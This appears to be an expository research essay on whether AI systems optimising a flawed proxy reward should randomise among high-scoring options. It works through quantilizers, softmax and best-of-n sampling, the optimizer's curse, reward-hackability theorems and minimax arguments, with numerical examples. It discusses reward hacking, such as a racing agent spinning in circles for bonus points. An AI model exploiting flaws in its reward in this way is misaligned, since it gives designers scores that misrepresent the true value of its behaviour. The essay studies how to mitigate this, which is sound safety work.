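# Stochastic and deterministic policies under a proxy reward: when spreading is justified and what it costs in true value

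## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that maximize a numerical score, called the reward. Designers have to write the reward themselves or train another model to supply it, and the result usually only approximates what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that raised its score by spinning in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track.

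The true reward R measures what the designers want, and the proxy reward R̃ is the score the system optimises in its place. Some proxies are hand-written formulas, and others are reward models, which are networks trained on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. Either kind can track the true reward well over ordinary behaviour and still be badly wrong about the highest-scoring behaviour, because a search for the highest score also finds behaviour that the proxy overrates. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this in *Embedded Agency* as Goodhart's law, the tendency of optimisation to amplify small differences between a stated goal and the real one.

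They also give the intuition for a remedy. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe. Searching hard for the apple that scores best on a flawed measure may not be, because the flaw may be what makes the rotten apple score best. So perhaps a system with an imperfect proxy should choose at random among several high-scoring options. It would then sometimes lose true value by passing over the top-scoring option when nothing was wrong with it.

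A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing among options. It is deterministic if it always chooses the same option in a given situation, and stochastic if it chooses at random, with probability π(a) for option a. Suppose there are five options, A to E, with proxy scores of 10, 9.5, 9, 8.5 and 4. The proxy optimiser is the option with the highest proxy score, here A. The near-optimal region contains every option whose proxy score is within a chosen margin ε of the highest, so a margin of 1.5 gives A, B, C and D. The large gap between D and E makes that margin an easy choice, but real scores seldom have such a clear gap.

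Membership of the region depends only on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues define the equivalent region for whole policies in sequential problems. They prove that, however small the positive margin, this region contains a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, unless the two rewards rank all of its policies identically or one of the rewards is constant across it.

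### Four ways to spread

The plainest method gives every option in the near-optimal region the same probability:

π(a) = 1/|N| if a is in the near-optimal region N, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, each of A to D gets a probability of a quarter. *A Self-Taught Artificial Agent for Multi-Physics Computational Model Personalization* (2016) describes a similar rule in an applied setting. Its agent planned with a decision model partly estimated from data, so the computed best action could be wrong. The agent therefore kept every action whose normalised value reached 4/5, a threshold set empirically, and chose among them at random with probability proportional to value.

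A quantilizer needs one more ingredient, a base distribution D over the options, such as the choices people make when they do the task themselves. It ranks options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability and rescales what it has kept:

π(a) = D(a)/q above the cut-off, the remaining probability for the option at the cut-off, and 0 below it.

With a uniform base and q = 0.4, A and B get a half each. With q = 0.5, A and B get 0.4 each and C gets the remaining 0.2. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the worry behind it with an agent told to make money on the stock market and built without regard for whether it causes a crash. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) explains that q = 1 reproduces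 the base distribution, while q shrinking to 0 leaves only the highest-scoring option that the base distribution ever produces. In between, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and the quantilizer's worst-case guarantees depend on that cap.

A softmax policy has no cut-off. It weights each option by the exponential of its score:

π(a) ∝ exp(R̃(a)/τ), or, with a base distribution, π(a) ∝ D(a) exp(R̃(a)/τ).

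The temperature τ sets the spread. When τ is close to 0, nearly all the probability goes to the option with the top score. As τ becomes very high, the policy approaches the base distribution, or a uniform draw if there is none. At τ = 1 the five options get about 45, 28, 17, 10 and 0.1 per cent. The version with a base distribution is the exact solution of a common training objective, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, write as expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence. KL divergence is the average, under the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each option's probability under the policy to its probability under the base distribution. Their parameter β is the inverse of τ, so a larger β means less spreading. Bounds on the loss from using a softmax policy usually depend on τ and the number of options.

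With a large language model nobody can list all the possible answers, let alone score them. Best-of-n gets round this by drawing n answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces that last step with a softmax draw among the n candidates Y₁ to Yₙ:

probability of returning Yᵢ = exp(R̃(Yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(R̃(Yⱼ)/τ).

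This becomes ordinary best-of-n as τ falls to 0, and a single draw from the base model as τ grows. If τ is fixed and n grows, it approaches the softmax policy with a base distribution. Ordinary best-of-n is already stochastic because its candidates are sampled at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the strength of this selection as a parameter to tune, since the best setting depends on how far the proxy departs from the true reward.

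These methods are more alike than their formulas suggest. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that most alignment policies have the form

π(a) ∝ D(a) f(R̃(a)),

where f never decreases as the score rises. For softmax, f is an exponential. For the uniform draw and the quantilizer it is essentially a step, and for best-of-n it is a power of the option's rank under the base distribution. All of them trust the proxy's ordering. They differ in how steeply they act on it and in which base distribution they start from.

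### What averaging does to reward

The value J of a policy is the true reward it earns in expectation, and J̃ is its expected proxy reward. For a single choice,

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) R(a).

This is linear in the probabilities, so a random choice earns the weighted average of what its options earn, which is never more than the best option earns.

In a sequential problem the system acts many times and its actions affect what it meets later, so the linearity lies elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues use discounted visit counts: for each state s and action a, the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with later visits counting for less. Value is then the sum of reward times visit count,

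J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a),

which is linear in the counts F and in general not in the action probabilities. Their hallway example shows why the distinction matters. Tossing one coin at the start, and then walking left or right for good, earns exactly the average of "always left" and "always right". Tossing a fresh coin at every step is a different behaviour. If each end of the hallway lies two steps from the middle, the walker with a fresh coin each time is back in the middle after two steps half the time. "Choosing at random" can mean either, and an averaging argument that holds for the single coin may fail for the repeated one.

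Linearity also depends on scoring one draw at a time. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, draw several actions and score the policy by the best of them under each reward function that might be the true one. Suppose only one of two options, A or B, is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Two draws that are both A include the good option half the time, while two independent draws, each equally likely to be A or B, include it three-quarters of the time. This gain requires someone to pick the better draw afterwards, so a system that has to act once does not get it.

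### The accounting identity

The overestimate of an option is its proxy score minus its true reward, e(a) = R̃(a) − R(a). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls this quantity the reward gap, and counts it as reward hacking when the gap is very large for some state and action. Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" only when optimising the proxy leads to poor true performance. Their usage fits the present question better, because a large overestimate does no damage unless a policy chooses the overestimated option. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves a version of this for policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy's probabilities step by step towards higher reward. It shows that wrong scores hardly change the result of training when they fall on outputs the starting policy rarely produces. An exhaustive search for the top score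 can still select such an output if its score is too high.

What matters for a policy, then, is its mean overestimate, ē(π) = Σₐ π(a) e(a). By linearity, J(π) = J̃(π) − ē(π). Write this once for a spread policy π and once for the proxy optimiser a\*, then subtract:

J(π) − J(a\*) = [e(a\*) − ē(π)] − [J̃(a\*) − J̃(π)].

The left side is the true value gained by spreading. The first bracket is the fall in mean overestimate, and the second is the proxy value lost. Spreading raises true value only if the fall in overestimate exceeds the loss in proxy value. In sequential problems, the same identity holds with visit counts in place of probabilities. Carey similarly splits true performance into the sum of an explicit reward and an unknown implicit one, which is the overestimate with its sign reversed.

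The identity is arithmetic, so it holds however errors arise, as long as the proxy and true reward are in the same units. Designers can calculate the proxy sacrifice in one bracket, or estimate it by sampling, before they deploy anything, but calculating the fall in overestimate in the other bracket would require the true reward, which they don't have.

Each of the five options has a true value 0.5 below its proxy score, except that one of A to D has a flaw the proxy misses and loses a further 7.5. If the flawed option is A, the true values are 2, 9, 8.5, 8 and 3.5, in order. The table shows how each method does in that case and in the case where no option is flawed. The quantilizer and the softened best-of-two use a uniform base distribution.

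| Method | Probability of A | Proxy value | True value if A is flawed | True value if nothing is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy optimiser | 1 | 10 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Uniform over A to D | 0.25 | 9.25 | 6.875 | 8.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0.50 | 9.75 | 5.5 | 9.25 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.45 | 9.54 | 5.63 | 9.04 |
| Softened best-of-two, τ = 1 | 0.29 | 9.12 | 6.42 | 8.62 |

When A is flawed, switching from the proxy optimiser to the uniform draw lowers the mean overestimate from 8 to 2.375, a drop of 5.625. Subtracting the proxy sacrifice of 0.75 leaves 4.875, which equals the rise in true value from 2 to 6.875. Regret is the true value of the best available choice, here B, minus the true value of the choice made. It is 7 for the proxy optimiser and 2.125 for the uniform draw.

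If no option is flawed, every option is overestimated by the same 0.5, so the first bracket is zero and the draw simply loses its 0.75. An error that inflates all scores equally gives no reason to spread, however large it is.

The loss in true value can also exceed the proxy sacrifice. If B is the flawed option, the proxy optimiser's choice is sound and earns 9.5, but the draw still earns 6.875 because a quarter of its probability lands on the flaw. Spreading loses 2.625, three and a half times the proxy value given up. The same happens if the flaw is in C or D. The case for spreading therefore depends on whether errors are concentrated at the very top of the proxy's ranking or scattered through the near-optimal region.

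The base distribution can considerably change the true value of a stochastic policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which a language model produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the third output has the highest proxy score but the lowest true acceptability. A uniform draw between the two highest scorers would have a true value of 0.65. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would put 96 per cent of its probability on the first output and have a true value of 0.88, while giving up about 0.02 in proxy score. It does well because the model rarely produces the third output. If the model produced that output half the time, the same quantilizer would always choose it.

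### Spreading is not exploration

Learning systems also randomise to gather information, because a system that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another is better. They can stop randomising once they finish learning. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses training that adds random noise to the policy's parameters, and bounds how far the deterministic policy, with the noise removed, falls short of the best deterministic one.

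Exploration of this kind does not correct a faulty proxy. If every trial of A returns a score of 10, more trials only make that estimate more certain. Spreading here means randomness that remains in the finished policy because its designers doubt the score. Exploration and spreading are easy to confuse because a bonus for entropy (a measure of how random a policy is) can serve either purpose. GX-Chen and colleagues note that such a bonus leaves some probability on every action, including very bad ones, which lowers expected reward.

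This leaves two questions for the evidence. The first is whether spreading is justified. That depends on what assumptions about the overestimates make the first bracket of the identity larger than the second, and whether designers can have grounds for those assumptions without seeing the true reward. The second is how much true value a spread policy gives up, both when the proxy optimiser was sound and when the flaw is among the alternatives.

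## Arguments from expected value: when one fixed choice is enough

Designers who distrust a proxy usually have some idea of how it could be wrong. Suppose they can list the reward functions that might be the true one, R₁, R₂ and so on, and assign each a probability pᵢ given the proxy scores. They can then judge a policy by averaging its value under each Rᵢ, weighted by pᵢ. By that standard, some fixed choice always does at least as well as randomising.

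### The proof

For a single choice, the expected true value of a policy π is

Σᵢ pᵢ Σₐ π(a) Rᵢ(a) = Σₐ π(a) m(a), where m(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(a).

Here m(a) is the expected true reward of option a, averaged over our uncertainty about the reward. The right-hand side is a weighted average of these values, so the option with the highest m does at least as well as any random policy. A random policy does equally well only if every option it might pick has the highest m.

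The best fixed choice is not always the option with the highest proxy reward. The table gives expected true values for the earlier five-option example, where a flaw lowers the true value of one of A to D by 7.5, under three beliefs about which option has the flaw.

| Probability that A, B, C, D is flawed | A | B | C | D | Uniform draw over A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 7.625 | 7.125 | 6.625 | 6.125 | 6.875 |
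| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.25 | 8.25 | 7.75 | 7.25 | 6.875 |
| about 0.35, 0.28, 0.22, 0.15 | 6.875 | 6.875 | 6.875 | 6.875 | 6.875 |

The draw earns 6.875 in every row because exactly one of the four options is flawed and the draw picks it a quarter of the time. If each option is equally likely to be flawed, A is still the best choice. If A is probably the flawed one, B is best and beats the draw by 1.375. Suspicion of the top-scoring option is therefore a reason to choose another option rather than draw at random. The draw beats A once the probability that A is flawed passes 0.35, but then at least one of B, C and D beats the draw. Designers who know only that A is suspect may not know which of the three does so, and minimax reasoning, which needs no probabilities, can then give a different answer.

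People often spread their choices even when the proof shows they should not. If a reward is on the left nine times in ten, always going left finds it 90 per cent of the time, while randomly going left nine times in ten finds it only 82 per cent. This habit is called probability matching. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched probabilities and rats almost always chose the better option.

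The proof carries over to sequential problems. Value is linear in visit counts, so averaging over the possible rewards gives the same result as using one averaged reward function, R̄(s,a) = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s,a). The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. As Eysenbach and Levine recall, such a process always has a deterministic optimal policy if the system can observe the state. Working backwards shows why. Once the best continuation from each later state is settled, each action in the current state has a definite value, and choosing at random earns only the average of those values. If the system learns about the true reward as it goes along, its best action may depend on what it has seen so far, but a fixed rule that maps what it has seen to an action is still enough.

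Designers who fear a disaster more than they value an equal gain can replace each true reward with a utility that counts bad outcomes more heavily, and the same proof applies to the averaged utilities. In the first row of the table, A is flawed with probability one quarter, and a uniform draw lands on the flaw with the same probability, so drawing once does not make disaster less likely. Drawing repeatedly does even out the results if the flaw stays in one place. Taking A every time earns either always 9.5 or always 2 per choice, whereas repeated draws average close to 6.875 wherever the flaw is. But cycling through A, B, C and D in a fixed order evens out the results just as well, without randomness.

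The proof shows that a good fixed choice exists, but not how to find it. Nobody can calculate m for every possible answer from a language model, and a random method may take much less computation than searching for the best fixed answer. That would be an argument about computation, though, and would need its own evidence.

### The optimiser's curse

Even when every score is unbiased, the highest one usually overestimates its option's true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each gets an independent estimate with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options, the highest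 estimate would average about 2.

An option can score highest because it is good or because its error happened to be large and positive, and choosing the top score selects for both. Luck matters less when the true values are further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected figures. When the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (first published as 0.22), and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73 per cent of the time. When they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is correct 98 per cent of the time.

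A uniform draw over the three options would remove the disappointment completely, which seems to favor spreading, but it would pick the best option only a third of the time, however far apart the true values were. When all three true values are zero, the draw doesn't change the expected true value. It lowers both the mean overestimate and the mean proxy value by 0.85, so the two brackets of the accounting identity cancel.

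The mistake is to treat an inflated forecast as if it were a bad choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two for organisations that test several treatments in a randomised experiment and then deploy the best performer. They define three quantities:

- the selective winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true mean;
- the global winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus the true mean of the best treatment;
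- regret, which is the selective curse minus the global curse.

If A is flawed in the five-option example, the selective curse is 10 − 2 = 8, the global curse is 10 − 9 = 1, and the regret is 7. Lowering the estimate of A from 10 to 2 would make the forecast accurate, but it would reduce the regret only if the system also switched to another option. An inflated forecast causes no regret when the chosen option is the best one anyway. Berman and colleagues point out that regret depends only on which treatment the decision-maker picks. No method was best for every purpose in their simulations. To keep regret low, they recommend picking the treatment with the highest observed average whenever the treatments really differ. They recommend corrected estimates for forecasting how the winner will perform, unless the differences are large.

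Their result favours the proxy optimiser, but it comes from a setting where every treatment's outcomes have the same variance. Proxy errors need not be so even. The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to correct the scores with Bayesian reasoning before comparing them, and a simple version shows when this changes the choice. Suppose that true values are normally distributed around a mean μ with variance v, and that the score of option a has an independent normal error with variance sₐ. The expected true value of the option, given its score, is then

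m(a) = μ + wₐ(R̃(a) − μ), where wₐ = v/(v + sₐ).

The correction pulls every score towards μ, and pulls noisier scores further. If all the scores are equally noisy, their order stays the same, so the designers should expect less from the winner but still choose it. If some are noisier than others, the order can change. For example, if μ = 5 and v = 4, a score of 10 with an error variance of 12 shrinks to 6.25, while a score of 9.5 with an error variance of 1 shrinks only to 8.6. The designers should then choose the second option every time. Choosing the highest m also leads to no disappointment on average, provided the prior and the error variances are right.

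Statisticians have long dealt with this problem by correcting the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author co-wrote a paper using the same kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis as Smith and Winkler, a year after theirs. In this analysis, the data on all the options help to set the prior for each. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, corrects the results of online experiments with a shrinkage factor specific to each experiment, and reports less bias than with existing methods. Unlike a uniform factor, specific factors can change the ranking of the options.

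Correcting a proxy reward is harder than correcting the results of an online experiment. An experimenter can estimate the noise from the data, but designers may have no record of how wrong a reward model is about behaviour that nobody has tried. If they underestimate the errors at the top of the ranking, they will correct too little where the system searches hardest. If expected true value falls once the proxy score passes some point, they also need to know roughly where that point is. These difficulties don't make a random draw better on expected value, but they do mean that the quality of the fixed choice depends on how accurate the designers' beliefs are.

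### Where the proof fails

The proof requires that value is linear in the policy's probabilities (or in its visit counts) and that the chances of the different true rewards don't depend on the policy. Stochastic policies can be strictly better when either condition fails, or when the designers restrict which policies the system may use.

A fixed choice can fail when information is hidden from an agent that has no memory. In *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, Rahme (2022) describes an agent that sees a picture of an animal and guesses its name until it is right. If its policy always maps the picture to the same wrong name, it will repeat that name forever, whereas an agent that guesses at random will eventually succeed.

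Eysenbach and Levine work out the best random policy for problems of this kind. Their simplest example is a cookie hidden in one of two jars. The searcher has a belief p(i) about which jar holds it, opens one jar per try, and draws from the same distribution π each time because it remembers nothing. If the cookie is in jar i, each try succeeds with probability π(i), so the search takes 1/π(i) tries on average. Averaging over the searcher's beliefs gives

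T(π) = Σᵢ p(i)/π(i).

This is not linear in π. As π(i) falls towards zero, the cost of searching for a cookie in jar i grows without limit, so every jar with some chance of holding it needs some probability. To minimise T while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, the searcher has to make p(i)/π(i)² equal for all jars. That gives

π(i) ∝ √p(i), with a minimum of T = (Σᵢ √p(i))².

With beliefs of 0.9 for the left jar and 0.1 for the right, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1. The best memoryless searcher therefore opens the left jar with probability 3/4 and needs 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 tries on average.

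| Search rule | Average tries needed | Chance of success on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | Infinite | 90% |
| Left or right with equal probability | 2 | 50% |
| Left with probability 0.9 | 2 | 82% |
| Left with probability 0.75 | 1.6 | 70% |
| Left first, then right, with memory | 1.1 | 90% |

A searcher with memory can open the left jar first and then, if it is empty, the right one. This takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 tries on average without randomising, and the searcher only has to remember whether it has already had a try. Randomness can substitute for that memory, but here it takes quite a few more tries on average. Eysenbach and Levine also give the example of a physician who tries one medicine after another until a patient recovers, but a physician who remembers earlier prescriptions can work through a fixed list. Rahme's guesser could likewise cross off the names that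 have failed.

It also matters how much randomness a policy has and where. Opening the jars with equal probability takes 2 tries on average, no better than matching the beliefs exactly. Rahme argues more generally that adding uniform randomness everywhere is suboptimal, and that a policy's randomness should reflect where the agent is uncertain.

Eysenbach and Levine use the result to explain why training with an entropy bonus often works well. If the reward for each option is half the logarithm of the belief, ½ log p(i), then maximising reward plus entropy produces the square-root policy. On ten randomly generated five-option problems, this training converged to the policy with the fewest expected tries. For longer tasks, they prove that a suitable reward exists if some policy can produce the square-root distribution over whole courses of action, but they acknowledge that the proof does not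 show how to find that reward. They also observe that many papers train a stochastic policy with an entropy bonus and then evaluate its deterministic version, which suggests that those researchers wanted the randomness mainly for training.

For a system with a faulty proxy, the search case applies only under rather special conditions: the system must get another try after a failure, the failure must have only minor consequences, and something must stop the search when it succeeds. If the system acts only once, "always left" succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the square-root rule only 70 per cent.

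A limit on an average can make a mixture of options better than any fixed choice, even when the objective is linear. Suppose option X is worth 10 and causes 2 units of pollution, option Y is worth 4 and causes none, and a rule limits average pollution to 1 unit. The only fixed choice that meets the limit is Y, which is worth 4. Tossing a fair coin between X and Y also meets the limit and earns 7 on average. If the system chooses many times and the limit applies to the long-run average, alternating between X and Y achieves the same result without randomness.

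Some of the spreading methods build in such a limit or penalty. A quantilizer maximises proxy value under its 1/q cap, and no deterministic policy can satisfy that cap when every option's base probability is below q. The KL penalty behind the softmax policy is not linear in the probabilities. In both cases randomising is optimal because the designers wrote the limit or penalty into the problem. They may have had good reasons for doing so, but the fact that the solution is stochastic does not justify their choice.

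The proof that one fixed choice is enough fails when an opponent can adapt, because the chances of the different outcomes then depend on the policy itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices. Eysenbach and Levine give this as the other main strength of stochastic policies besides search. It can matter for a proxy when people can study the system and change where the proxy goes wrong, as when spammers learn which messages a filter lets through. It matters less when the flaw is a mistake in a reward model that stays the same whatever the policy does. Randomising also stops helping if the opponent sees the chosen action before responding.

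### Proxies that reverse the ranking of policies

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a change that raises proxy value could ever lower true value, a question that can be answered without probabilities. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. Two rewards are always unhackable if they are equivalent (they rank all the policies identically) or if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy in the set the same value).

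One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true value. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. It gives some plans with different true values the same score, but it never ranks a plan above one with a higher true value.

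That changes once the robot can choose at random. A plan that cleans the attic for certain has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A plan that cleans the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability one half has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. The first plan is now better under the proxy reward, but the second is better under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, any two unhackable rewards are either equivalent or include a trivial one. The proof uses the fact that value is linear in visit counts, so each non-trivial reward has a direction in which changing the counts raises value fastest. If the two rewards' directions differ, some small change in the counts raises one value and lowers the other, and the set of all stochastic policies allows that change. The same argument applies to any set of policies that allows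 small changes in every direction, including the near-optimal region and the set of policies that give some action in each state at least a stated probability below 1. Requiring policies to be almost deterministic therefore does not avoid the result.

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem, because the policies cannot be varied by small amounts. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward, such a set has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. To find it, they gradually turn the true reward into its opposite and stop at the first point where two policies with different true values become equal. At that point, no pair of policies has had its order reversed.

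The original theorem required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, as with any set of only two policies, every reward ranks the policies in one order along the line, in the reverse order, or all equal. Any two unhackable rewards are then equivalent, or at least one is trivial. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight. The deterministic policies for a single choice among three or more options satisfy the corrected condition.

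*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mainly concerns errors in the system's model of how its environment behaves, rather than errors in the reward. It reproves the theorem about large policy sets with a more general method that covers both kinds of error. The guarantee for finite policy sets has no counterpart for errors in the model.

These theorems do not show that deterministic policies are safer under a faulty proxy. The example Skalse and colleagues use to introduce the first theorem shows why. An agent at position B can stay there or move to its neighbours A and C. The true reward follows a smooth curve, and the proxy replaces the curve with a single step. With numbers chosen for illustration, let A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 9 and proxy rewards of 0, 5 and 5. The proxy never reverses the true order of two positions. But if the agent tosses a fair coin between A and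 C, its proxy value is 2.5, lower than the 5 for staying at B, while its true value is 5, higher than the 2 for staying. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the true order of these two policies, and the stochastic policy is the better one.

Reversals can also go the other way. Suppose the cleaning robot cleans the attic for certain and the bedroom with probability one half. It has a higher proxy value than a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen, 1.5 against 1, but a lower true value, 1.5 against 2. The theorem guarantees only that some reversed pair exists. It does not establish whether the stochastic policy in the pair is better or worse, or whether a system would ever move from one policy to the other. Adding stochastic policies to a set does not change the true value of any policy already in it. It also does not raise the highest attainable proxy value, because a deterministic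 policy can always attain it.

A reversal can be tiny. Suppose three options have true rewards of 10, 9 and 8, and the proxy is correct except that it scores the middle one 9.01. Choosing the top option with probability 0.5025 and the bottom one otherwise has a value of 9.005 under both rewards. The proxy ranks this mixture below the middle option and the true reward ranks it above, so the pair is hackable, but choosing the middle option loses only 0.005 of true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore proposes a weaker test for world models that counts only reversals larger than a margin on both sides. Similarly, if the proxy score of every option is within η of its true reward, no two policies for a single choice, random or fixed, can be ranked in opposite orders by more than η under both rewards.

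The theorem about finite sets guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists for each true reward, but designers who choose a deterministic policy have no assurance that theirs is one. If A is flawed in the five-option example, A is better than B by 0.5 under the proxy but worse by 7 under the true reward, with no randomness involved. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also list quantilizers, which are stochastic, among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward.

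## Arguments from the worst case: when randomising protects

Calculating a policy's expected value requires a probability for each possible true reward. Designers who know that the proxy overrates one of four options, but not which one, may not trust any probabilities they could assign. They can instead list the true rewards they consider possible and judge each policy by its lowest value across them. By this minimax standard, a random choice can be strictly better than every fixed choice.

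### A game against an adversary

The standard is easiest to picture as a game. The designers choose a policy π. An imaginary adversary, who knows π, then picks the true reward R from a stated set 𝓡 so as to make the policy's value as low as possible. Finally, the system draws its option. The designers want the policy that achieves

max over π of min over R in 𝓡 of Σₐ π(a) R(a).

The adversary knows the probabilities in π but not which option the system will draw, and randomising can help only because of that ignorance.

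In the five-option example, 𝓡 contains four true rewards, one for each option that could be flawed. A policy earns the average of the options' unflawed values (9.5, 9, 8.5, 8 and 3.5), weighted by its choice probabilities, less 7.5 times the probability that it chooses the flawed option. The adversary therefore puts the flaw in whichever of the four options the policy is most likely to choose. Always choosing A guarantees only 2, whereas drawing uniformly from A to D earns 6.875 wherever the flaw is.

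The best fixed choice by this standard is E, not A. E guarantees 3.5 because the flaw cannot be there, while B, C and D guarantee 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Cautious designers who had to fix one option would pick E, even though it has the lowest score. The draw guarantees almost twice as much as E.

No policy can guarantee more than 6.875. Suppose the adversary also randomises, using the flaw probabilities that make A to D equal in the expected-value comparison (about 0.35, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.15). Each of these options is then worth 6.875 on average and E is worth 3.5, so no policy can do better than 6.875 on average against this adversary. The minimax policy is always a best policy under some least favourable belief like this one, so it is consistent with the proof that one fixed choice is enough. Under this belief, always choosing A does as well as the draw. But A's average depends on the belief being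 right, whereas the draw averages 6.875 whichever of the four has the flaw.

The guarantee applies to the average over the random draw. If A is flawed, the system still picks A a quarter of the time and gets 2.

How widely to spread depends on how bad the feared flaw is compared with the gaps between scores. If the flaw lowered an option's value by 2 instead of 7.5, the minimax policy would drop D and draw uniformly from A, B and C. This policy guarantees 8.33, against 8.25 for the draw over all four and 7.5 for A alone. If the flaw lowered the value by less than 0.5, A would be the best option even when flawed, so the designers should always choose it.

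### Few flaws or many

Now suppose that every proxy score may be wrong by up to δ, independently of the others. The adversary lowers every option's true reward to δ below its score, so a policy π earns J̃(π) − δ. The loss is the same for every policy, as with any error that inflates all scores equally, so the proxy optimiser does best and randomising only lowers the proxy value.

When the adversary can spoil more than one option but not all of them, whether randomising protects depends on how many it can spoil. The table uses the same five-option example but allows up to four flaws among options A to D, each of which lowers an option's true value by 7.5.

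| Flaws allowed among A to D | Always A | Uniform draw over A to D | Always E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.875 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.125 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

With one or two flaws, the uniform draw is the best policy, but with three or four, always choosing E is best and no mixture improves on it. The worst-case argument for randomising therefore depends on having a reason to think that few of the top-scoring options are flawed. Designers often lack such a reason, because a single mistake can affect many options. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, all of the highest-scoring answers may be too long, and a random draw among them would not avoid the flaw.

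### Minimax regret

Worst-case value can favour a mediocre option like E merely because nothing can go wrong with it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use regret instead. They study sequential problems in which a user has only partly specified the reward, for instance by giving upper and lower bounds for each state and action. They measure a whole policy's regret against the best policy for the true reward R. A policy's maximum regret is its regret under the worst R in 𝓡, and the minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

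Minimising maximum regret is again a game against an adversary, but the adversary now chooses the reward under which the designers' policy falls furthest behind a rival policy. A low reward that hurts all policies equally causes no regret. If a policy's maximum regret is 1, no other policy can beat it by more than 1, whichever reward in the set is the true one.

Under this standard, randomising can help even when errors are independent. Take two options with the same proxy score, each wrong by up to δ in either direction. If the system always chooses the first, the adversary makes that one δ worse than its score and the other δ better, which causes a regret of 2δ. An even mix earns the average of the two and has a regret of δ. If one option scores higher by a gap g of less than 2δ, the best mix gives it probability

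p = 1/2 + g/(4δ), with a maximum regret of δ − g²/(4δ).

For example, when g = δ, the system chooses the higher-scoring option with probability 0.75, and the maximum regret falls from δ to 0.75δ. Once g reaches 2δ, the lower-scoring option cannot be better, so the system should always choose the higher-scoring one.

This benefit shrinks as the number of options grows. With k equally scored options, the adversary can make one good and the rest bad. A uniform draw then picks the good one with probability 1/k, so its maximum regret is 2δ(1 − 1/k), and no policy does better. That is δ for two options, 1.5δ for four and 1.998δ for a thousand. A language model choosing among a huge number of answers would gain almost no worst-case protection from randomising if the errors in the answers' scores were independent.

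In the five-option example with one flaw, the maximum regret is 7 for always choosing A, 6 for always choosing E, and 2.625 for the uniform draw. The minimax-regret policy chooses A with probability 0.30 and B, C and D with probability 0.233 each, for a maximum regret of 2.45. A gets slightly more probability because it is the best option whenever the flaw is elsewhere.

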